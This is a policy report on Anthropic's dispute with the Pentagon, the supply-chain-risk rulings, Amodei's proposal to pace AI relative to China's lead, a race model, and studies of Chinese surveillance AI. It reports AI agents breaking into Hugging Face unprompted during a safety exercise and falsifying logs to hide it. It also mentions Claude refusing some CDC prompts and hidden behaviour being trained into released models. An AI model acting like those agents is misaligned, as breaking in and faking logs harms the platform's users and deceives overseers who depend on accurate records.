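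The government side supported part of Amodei's argument, perhaps unintentionally. Its lawyers conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. At a hearing in May, two appeal judges who would later rule for the Pentagon made similar remarks. Gregory Katsas said "the model is still unpredictable", and Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The judges were explaining why the Pentagon might distrust Claude. But if Claude is that hard to predict, Amodei was right to keep it out of unsupervised weapons, and a rival's model would have the same problem.

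### The Pentagon's own tests

The Pentagon has had rules for autonomous weapons since 2012. Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023, defines these weapons much as the Geneva experts do. It sets conditions for developing and fielding them but does not ban them.

| | What the directive demands | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar conditions | Tests in realistic settings against an enemy who adapts | How many trials to run, and what error rate is acceptable |
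| Predictability | The weapon keeps to its commander's limits on time and area, or else breaks off or asks its operator | How a model that is confidently wrong would know to break off |
| Human oversight | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | What counts as appropriate, which can differ from weapon to weapon |
| Accountability | Senior officials approve the weapon before development and again before fielding | Who answers when an approved weapon kills the wrong person |

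Under the directive, a commander can exercise "human judgment" by deciding when, where and why to launch the weapon, so a person does not have to control each shot. Operators must be able to understand the controls, and the department must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

A system must be tested again after any change to its operating state. This would be a heavy burden for a weapon built on a model like Claude. Anthropic upgrades Claude by training a new model to replace the old one, since it cannot patch Claude like an ordinary program, so each upgrade would presumably require a new round of tests.

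The directive's conditions are close to what Amodei asked for, and a weapon that truly met them would satisfy much of his objection. The disagreement is about who can relax those conditions. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", and the secretary can rewrite the directive, provided that he tells Congress within 30 days. The department must also tell Congress about waivers and, until the end of 2029, send it an annual report on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Legislators can therefore notice a change, but can stop it only by passing a law. Hegseth, who sees barriers in testing as a danger in themselves, could not have rewritten a contractual ban in the same way.

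### The case for letting elected officials decide

Trump made the Pentagon's case on 27 February, when he posted that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

Both posts were full of insults but also contained a serious argument. Nobody elected Amodei, whereas voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a weapon. If every supplier attached its own moral conditions, an officer would have to know which company's rules applied to each piece of software. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

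Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the bans. Lin, however, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage limits. If Michael remembers correctly, requiring a call was a bad idea, because an officer with missiles coming in can't wait for a company to respond. A fixed ban known in advance avoids this problem, because the army can plan around it and buy something else for the forbidden task.

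The argument shows that the government should decide what its forces do, but not that a company has to build whatever the government wants. Amodei accepted the first point and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The appeal to elected government is also weaker for domestic surveillance than for weapons. It depends on citizens being able to criticise and replace their leaders. A government that can see every citizen's movements and contacts could use that information against journalists and opponents, weakening the check that made its decisions legitimate.

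### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth carried out his threat within hours of the deadline. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth also barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws. Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March, in two courts.

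On 26 March, Lin, a judge in San Francisco, suspended the measures challenged in her court. Her injunction restored the situation that existed before Trump's order, but the Pentagon could still lawfully stop using Claude and switch to other suppliers.

On 8 April the appeal court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the other designation. The country was at war with Iran, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the military obtains AI during a conflict. The Pentagon therefore kept removing Claude despite the injunction. The final rulings also conflicted.

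| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest wording | "Otherwise subvert" a national security system | "Otherwise manipulate" a technology product |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted, in the court's view | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
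| Ruling | Unlawful (Lin, 27 August) | Lawful (D.C. Circuit, 2–1, 25 September) |

Lin had good evidence that the Pentagon did not believe Anthropic would sabotage its own product. Days before the designation, Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract that "we are very close here". In April the government was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, which violated the First Amendment, and that they had denied Anthropic a fair process.

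Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, held that training a model not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulating it, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The court therefore did not need to find that Anthropic might be a saboteur. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" but considered only what it does, not why. They also saw no link between the designation and Amodei's advocacy, because the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic during years of that advocacy.

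Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" has to mean something deceptive, as the words around it do, because otherwise the government could blacklist any contractor that openly enforces a restriction it dislikes. The National Law Review adds that a software company could now be a supply chain risk if it can cut off customers who don't pay. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

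The September ruling left the Pentagon free to finish ending its work with Anthropic. It did not remove the company from the rest of the government, and Lin's order against the other designation still stands. The Pentagon had set itself a deadline of 30 September to end all work with the company, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. That month it said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in the Maven Smart System, a targeting system run by the contractor Palantir.

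On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

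### How much could Anthropic actually prevent?

Anthropic had less control over the military's use of Claude than either side's rhetoric implied. After Anthropic delivered Claude Gov to the Pentagon or its contractors, it could not see their prompts, change the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores. Lin found that the usage policy was purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

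This can be true even though the appeal court quoted Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude". Anthropic wrote its two bans into the contract, but it also trains its models to decline some requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. Katsas feared that the company might train similar refusals into a future military model. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. Such tests should catch an ordinary refusal fairly easily, though they could miss one that appears only in rare circumstances.

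Claude's weights were never public, but Anthropic's ability to monitor the Pentagon's use of the model was closer to what a developer has with a downloaded model than with a hosted one. Anthropic had to rely on the Pentagon to report breaches, and much of the work was classified. In June 2026 an interviewer asked Amodei about a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International describes as an unlawful American attack that killed 156 people. Amodei replied that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, and that such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines. The ban covered weapons with no human in the loop, so it did not apply when an officer approved a bad target suggested by an AI system.

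Anthropic did keep the power to withhold its next model. This gives it leverage when models improve quickly, because a customer whose copy is no longer updated soon falls behind. The leverage works only if no other supplier offers a similar model.

### Would other suppliers refuse too?

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. The Pentagon had already contracted Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT for GenAI.mil and had announced a deal for xAI's Grok. Hegseth's January memorandum ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Anthropic's refusal therefore delayed the Pentagon by roughly the time it took to switch vendors, for which the Pentagon allowed 180 days. It also deprived the Pentagon of whatever advantage Claude had over the replacements. The refusal may not have delayed fully autonomous weapons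 if none of these models was good enough to run one.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and accounts differ on whether the agreement included similar limits. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in a staff memo that the news site The Information published. He had just lost the customer to OpenAI, so his criticism deserves somewhat less weight.

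Any such contract can be judged by whether it forbids anything lawful. A clause that allows all lawful uses and requires compliance with the law and Directive 3000.09 adds little, because the Pentagon writes the directive. A technical filter under OpenAI's control could restrict more, but it would also block tasks the military customer considers lawful, which is what the D.C. Circuit held against Anthropic. After September, a supplier takes a legal risk by building in a real limit, but not by merely announcing one.

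Anthropic's refusal was costly, but the company survived. It told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100% and its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. But the D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. A drone maker whose only large customer is the Pentagon could not afford to refuse.

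Private refusal would slow the military more if several leading suppliers refused together. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, but their employers did not adopt Anthropic's position.

### Why open weights remove the power to refuse

Even an agreement among all the leading companies not to supply fully autonomous weapons would fail if an open-weight model were good enough to run them, because an army that had the weights would not need to negotiate with anyone. A licence might prohibit military use, but to enforce it the developer would have to discover the breach and then sue a defence ministry over a classified programme. The developer also cannot withhold the next version from one user while publishing it for everybody.

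The Pentagon's complaints about Anthropic also give any army a reason to prefer open weights. Michael worried that a hostile supplier might disable or alter a model during a war. A supplier can't do that to a copy on the army's own computers, although the developer could have trained hidden behaviour into it before release. Disputes over a supplier's conditions make open weights more attractive too.

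Open models limit what a company can achieve by refusing, in democracies and autocracies alike. Bengio and colleagues estimate that these models lag closed ones by less than a year, so a refusal gains less than a year. A law that binds the buyer does not have this weakness. If Congress banned the mass surveillance of Americans using purchased data, the ban would apply whether an agency used Claude, ChatGPT or a model it had downloaded for free.

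## The proposal to slow AI only as far as a lead over China allows

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerned one customer and two uses. In September 2026, Amodei called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei 2026).

He gave two reasons. First, since about the summer, AI systems had been doing more and more of the work of building their successors, which is known as recursive self-improvement, and progress had become drastically faster. Second, in July, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked. Nearly 700 agents broke in during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it, according to a Reuters report relayed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that is just as badly aligned could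 take over the entire internet.

### Three steps and a limit

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, and they report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else.
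2. AI companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, and take seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Under this plan, companies would keep training new models but spend more time making each one safe. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He argues that now even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

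Amodei writes that the second step, pacing in democracies, is "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", chiefly China. If American companies slow down by more than that lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed down will overtake them. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he supports: limits on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

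Amodei's proposal for the whole industry combines the two arguments into a single policy, in which denying AI to an authoritarian rival provides the time to make it safe. The proposal depends on what China is doing, unlike his refusal in February to supply fully autonomous weapons.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to explain why a careful developer would cut corners just because a rival exists.

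Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety effort, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

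Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.5, the follower has 1.2, enmity is 0.5, and both teams know all this. The leader tries a safety level of 0.8, which gives it a score of 0.7. The follower can beat that score by setting its own safety just below 0.5. Winning would then be worth almost 0.5 to the follower, whereas letting the leader win is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the follower races.

To stop this, the leader has to lower its safety to 0.6, which raises its score to 0.9. The follower can now win only with a safety level below 0.3, so winning is worth less than 0.3 to it, while holding back is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The follower no longer gains by racing, so the leader wins, and the chance of disaster is 40%.

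In general, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

Amodei's limit matches the second row. When enmity is 1, the leader can slow down for safety by as much as its lead, but no more. When enmity is lower, it can slow down further, because the follower would rather see a careful rival succeed than run a large risk of causing a disaster itself. Amodei's limit is therefore the model's worst case. It is right if Chinese developers would take any risk to avoid losing, and too strict otherwise.

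The model also shows why Amodei needs his second step. Only the lead over the nearest rival counts, and Anthropic's nearest rival is OpenAI, not a Chinese company. If the two American companies are level, neither can use their lead over China unless they coordinate. Armstrong and colleagues likewise recommend encouraging teams to merge, because more teams mean more danger in most versions of the model.

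The model's most surprising result is that more information about capabilities can increase the risk. Take two teams with an enmity of 1, whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, both take full precautions and the risk is zero. If each knows only its own, the average risk is 33%. If each knows both, it is 42%, because teams that know they are nearly level have the most to gain from taking fewer precautions. Public rankings of American and Chinese models could therefore make a close race more dangerous. Embedded evaluators would mostly reveal whether a company is taking precautions, and the model does not cover that kind of information.

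### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model simplifies the race. It assumes that all teams feel the same enmity, that everyone knows all teams' capabilities in the version where this information is public, and that the teams immediately reach a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The model also excludes rivals who would prefer a disaster to the other's victory.

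In the discussion *ai arms race* on the online forum LessWrong, readers pointed out further omissions. One suggested adding a government regulator. Another argued that developers may need some kinds of safety to make their systems work at all, in which case precautions would not always slow a team down. This is plausible for weapons, since a drone that attacks its own side's vehicles is both unsafe and useless.

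The model also assumes that whoever finishes first gets everything. That may suit an AI powerful enough to transform the world, but it fits most military and police uses badly, because an army can still use the second-best target-recognition software. It also assumes that the follower's capability is fixed, so the follower cannot learn from the leader, which may be the model's most important omission in the case of China.

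### How far behind is China?

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six to seven months behind the United States, and that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow American ones so closely. Chinese companies can train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, buy similar training materials more cheaply, read published research and benefit from espionage.

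Other measures are less consistent. The computing estimate in the table comes from *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, a January 2026 opinion column in Mint. The other figures come from Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI who has also written for ChinaTalk.

| Measure | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Model capability | China six to seven months behind | ChinaTalk |
| Share of the world's AI computing power | US about 75%, China about 15% | Mint |
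| Staff | DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025 | Qian |
| Pay | Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of what US labs pay | Qian |
| Total electricity generation | China about twice the US | Qian |

The first row is the most relevant to Amodei's proposal. He wants an extra year or two, but the lead is only about half a year. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, the lead would run out well before he got even one extra year. The larger gap of 13 to 14 months would barely cover that minimum. That gap is also an estimate of how far behind China would be without American help, and cutting off that help now would not create it immediately.

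ChinaTalk offers a way out of this problem. If Chinese progress depends partly on following American progress, then Chinese companies will also slow down when American ones do. The newsletter considers two ways of slowing:

- **Limits on development.** The government restricts the computing power that companies may use, or their use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to cost the United States a chunk of its lead but probably not all of it. Each further step in capability takes several times more computing power, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips loses less ground than one might expect.
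- **Delayed release.** Companies keep building but hold new models back for longer to test them. If following American models is worth six months to China, and American companies hold theirs back for an extra six months, Chinese companies lose about six months of new material to learn from. The real gap might then stay the same or even widen.

Delaying the release of models seems to barely reduce the lead over China, but it does the least about the dangers that alarmed Amodei. A company could hold back its models and still use them to build stronger ones, and the Hugging Face attack took place during an exercise, so a later release date would not have prevented it. Limits on development address those dangers more directly but reduce the lead more. ChinaTalk still concludes that the United States could regulate its own companies and might not need an agreement with China. That depends on how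 much Chinese companies rely on American ones, which is hard to measure from outside.

### How large a lead is enough?

Several people in Washington said that stricter chip controls and measures against distillation should come first, so that the United States would feel comfortable slowing AI development. When Qian asked there how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian concluded from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". If no lead is ever large enough, a policy of getting ahead first can postpone restraint indefinitely.

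Qian points out that China has remained behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score, yet Americans keep describing it as catching up, partly by switching to other measures. Some cite China's engineers, but of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. Others cite its electricity supply, but industry uses almost two-thirds of that, and power cannot replace the advanced chips China lacks. Still others cite the data China collects through surveillance, but such raw data is of limited use in the later stages of training, which require specialised material and now take up a growing share of companies' computing power. Qian sees this as mainly a psychological problem, since people can always find another reason to feel threatened.

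Amodei's formula is open to this objection because it limits how far democracies can slow down but does not specify a lead at which they must start. A politician could agree with the whole essay and still say every year that it is too early to slow down.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a lead is large enough for full safety once it equals enmity. But nobody knows how to convert such a lead into months, or how to measure Chinese enmity. As a practical alternative, the US government could announce in advance that American companies will accept certain limits whenever China trails by a stated number of months on a stated index. The rule would be crude, but voters could see whether the government had kept its word.

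A rule could also depend on what the AI is doing, regardless of the lead. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. If legislators wrote the speed limits to apply whatever China was doing, Qian's objection would be much weaker. But Amodei also repeated that authoritarian states must not build AI first, so he would have to say which principle takes priority when the two conflict.

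### Would a larger lead provoke China?

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. He also doubts that a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination, because factories, energy, minerals, logistics and alliances matter too.

The first reactions from China were hostile. The *Global Times*, a state newspaper, described the essay as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). A state newspaper would probably criticise any American plan to restrict China, so this is weak evidence of what the leadership would do. Still, a government that expects to fall permanently behind has more reason to steal model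 weights, spend heavily on its own projects and skip precautions.

In the race model, this could cancel out the benefit of a larger lead. If the United States increases its lead from 0.3 to 0.45, but the measures it uses raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety stays at 0.6 and the chance of disaster therefore stays at 40%.

The same model also gives Amodei's side a good argument. If two teams are exactly level and know it, neither takes any precautions if there is any enmity between them, so reducing the enmity would not help unless it disappeared entirely. A democracy that slowed down without a lead could leave the most powerful systems to an authoritarian regime, and those systems might not be safe either.

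So some lead helps, but how a country gains it matters. A lead from better research or better security against theft gives China less cause for complaint than one from blocking its purchases. It would be hard to build the whole lead through research and security, because American companies need chips to stay ahead and China needs them to catch up. The other way to escape the race is an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues suggest this could let teams take more precautions than competition allows.

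### What Washington and Beijing did next

Trump rejected a slowdown within days. He said the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, quoted in Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026). But later that month he and several AI companies signed a voluntary accord that, according to Amodei, advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators.

Xi Jinping visited Washington in the same month, and the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both said it was for exchanging views on risks and benefits and that the next exchange would take place by November. Neither announced any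 limit on how fast companies may develop AI.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the incident channel to work, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. He gave the example of an AI agent that breaks into computer systems in either country. The channel could keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not make accidents less likely.

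On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Amodei recommends the same combination of safety talks and firm export controls in his second essay.

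Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that it "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which reported Xi as saying more generally that the two countries should keep AI under human control, with no mention of military decisions. The same day, Trump told other Pacific leaders that he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

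If Bessent's account is accurate, the leaders of the two main AI powers have accepted part of the argument about weapons. But under his wording, a strike by one drone on one soldier might not count as a "major" action, and the decision to launch might count as enough human involvement, as it can under the Pentagon's directive. That same week, American diplomats in Geneva were still avoiding committing to a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

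The dialogue could also address the pace of AI development. In July, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare for slowing automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in capability and to prepare ways to verify compliance. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, is less hopeful. He said the September summit might already have achieved close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

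## Face recognition and political control in China

Anyone who wants to keep powerful AI from authoritarian regimes assumes that AI would make those regimes stronger. Researchers can test this in China, where police have been buying face recognition on a large scale for more than a decade and the finance ministry keeps a database of government contracts. Face recognition is an older kind of AI than the models Amodei wants to slow down, so the results apply to those models only indirectly.

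### Police purchases after protests

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied China's prefectures, the level of government below the province. They counted 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, using GDELT, a database of events extracted from news articles. They also searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 Chinese companies that make face-recognition software. About 28,000 of the contracts came from the police and other security agencies. In one, from 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

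The police bought more face recognition in the quarter after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases had hardly risen before the unrest, so the police were apparently reacting to it rather than preparing for it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. Departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks.

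Something else could still explain both the unrest and the purchases. A fast-growing city, for example, may have more labour disputes and also more money for software. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which officials don't control. When people protest in one part of China, local weather affects whether people elsewhere protest too. The researchers used 18 kinds of weather data, such as thunder, rain and wind speed, to predict unrest in each prefecture, and found that purchases followed the predicted unrest. Because the weather is effectively random, this is good evidence that unrest itself leads to purchases.

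The method fails if weather also influences purchases in some other way. A storm might damage the local economy and the government's budget, for instance, but adjusting for income and tax revenue hardly changed the result. The size of the effect is less certain because the procedure involves random draws. The main estimate based on weather was 0.38, but the median over 100 runs was 0.24.

### Did the software reduce protest?

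The purchases show that officials expected the software to help. To test whether it did, Beraja and colleagues measured how much unrest rose in weather that made it more likely. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, a one-standard-deviation increase in such weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation larger, unrest rose by about 0.69, a quarter less. An equally large increase in the combined stock of AI and cameras cut the effect of the weather by about half. Cameras alone did not reduce it.

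This evidence is weaker than the evidence on purchases, because officials chose where to buy the software. A prefecture with a lot of police AI may also have more informers or a more ruthless police chief, and that could be why it stayed calm. Beraja and colleagues ruled out some such explanations. AI purchases by non-security bodies such as hospitals and schools had no clear effect, so the result does not simply reflect a modern and efficient local government. Adjusting for police hiring also barely changed the result. Informers and unrecorded arrests are harder to rule out. The basic estimate falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, but meets it once the researchers adjust for population.

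Censorship could distort the results if officials hide more protests in the places with the most police AI. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest. They also found similar patterns for protests, demands and threats, even though some are more sensitive than others. Their results suggest that face recognition probably helped the police prevent some protests in the second half of the 2010s. The researchers do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

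### What the suppliers gained

Police contracts also helped the companies that won them. Beraja and colleagues studied companies whose first government contract came from a security agency in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Within two years, such a company had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of almost 49%, and about five of the ten were for commercial customers. The winners had not been releasing more software than other companies before the contract, which makes it less likely that the police had picked the most promising ones. The contracts may have helped partly by giving companies access to government data, such as street camera footage, which they could also use to develop products for other customers.

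The commercial figure is less reliable than the total because the researchers sorted the software by type of customer with a program that was right only about 72% of the time. They found no sign that companies without contracts suffered.

The contracts also roughly tripled a company's chance of starting to export. This is a problem for the distribution argument, because repression in China helps pay for substitutes that other governments can buy when an American supplier refuses to sell.

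### Which governments buy Chinese surveillance AI?

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) studied this trade internationally in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. They collected 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021, largely from company websites and news reports. China made 250 of the sales and the United States 215. The researchers used Polity scores, which rate political institutions, to divide buyers into mature democracies and a second group of autocracies and weak democracies. The second group is broader than this report's category of authoritarian regimes.

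| Average number of deals per buying country | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all suppliers | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies make more than twice as many purchases in total. They also tend to be richer, so Beraja and colleagues adjusted for the size of each economy and compared surveillance AI with other advanced technology, such as robots. After these adjustments, autocracies and weak democracies favour surveillance AI slightly, with the chance that a given pair of countries trade in it rising by about three percentage points. The pattern is much stronger in China's exports and absent from American ones. Compared with its other advanced exports, China is about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy.

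Autocracies and weak democracies were also roughly 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher, though the lowest of these estimates is statistically weak. Beraja and colleagues found no such increase before the unrest, in mature democracies, or in purchases from the United States.

The export study has no outside factor, like the weather, with which to isolate cause. A government facing protests may decide on a crackdown and buy whatever it needs, and purchases of Chinese arms follow a similar pattern. The quality of elections later fell more in countries that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, but Beraja and colleagues think that the purchases and the worse elections may both result from a government's decision to tighten control. Only 1 of 21 heavy importers later became a consolidated democracy,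 compared with 5 of the 23 others. With only six new democracies in total, two or three different outcomes could have erased the gap.

Refusals by American companies do not seem to explain China's role. Of the 23 American companies in the data, IBM, Microsoft and Google had banned some of these sales. The first ban came in 2018, and China's exports already leaned towards autocracies and weak democracies before then. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, in a version published by the Brookings Institution, proposes treating the technology like other products with global externalities, meaning harm to people outside the sale. Such rules would achieve little unless they bound China, the largest exporter.

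### From a phone call to a detention camp

The statistics do not show what the police do with the technology after they buy it. The best-documented system is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) in Xinjiang, a region in north-western China that is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), a security company took apart a copy of the phone app that officials use to communicate with the system. The process works roughly like this:

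1. The system collects data from cameras, checkpoints, parcel deliveries and devices that detect nearby phones. Officials visit people's homes and enter more details, such as the colour of their car. The system links all of this to each person's national identity number.
2. It flags anything it counts as abnormal. People attract attention if they use a phone registered to someone else, use more electricity than normal, or leave the area where they are registered without police permission. WhatsApp is one of 51 suspicious network tools. Chen, in *Human Rights Watch decodes surveillance app used to classify people*, reports that the authorities are most interested in 36 "person types".
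3. The app tells an official to investigate. The official questions the person, may search their phone, and reports back through the app, which also scores the official's performance.
4. Officials weigh the report with other information and decide what happens to the person. They may restrict the person's movements or send them to a "political education" camp. Courts and prosecutors appear to play no part.

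Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) describes a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. The system had flagged one of them, "Ms. T", for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. Human Rights Watch called the number and reached her sister. The authorities gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for detaining about a tenth of the people on the list, but did not accuse any of them of planning or supporting violence.

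The list came from an anonymous source and covers only one area, but Uyghurs abroad recognised the names of 18 close relatives on it. The system also appears to have spread. The company behind it built a system with the same name in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, a region with many Hui Muslims, according to a 2020 document for a procurement worth nearly $43 million. Officials in one part of Xinjiang also use IJOP data to choose politically reliable Uyghurs for factory work elsewhere in China.

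### How much of this depends on AI?

The IJOP seems to rely less on AI than its reputation suggests. According to Human Rights Watch, much of it appears to consist of simple rules, such as an order to investigate when a car's driver is not its registered owner. But the group could not examine the central system, which may do more advanced analysis.

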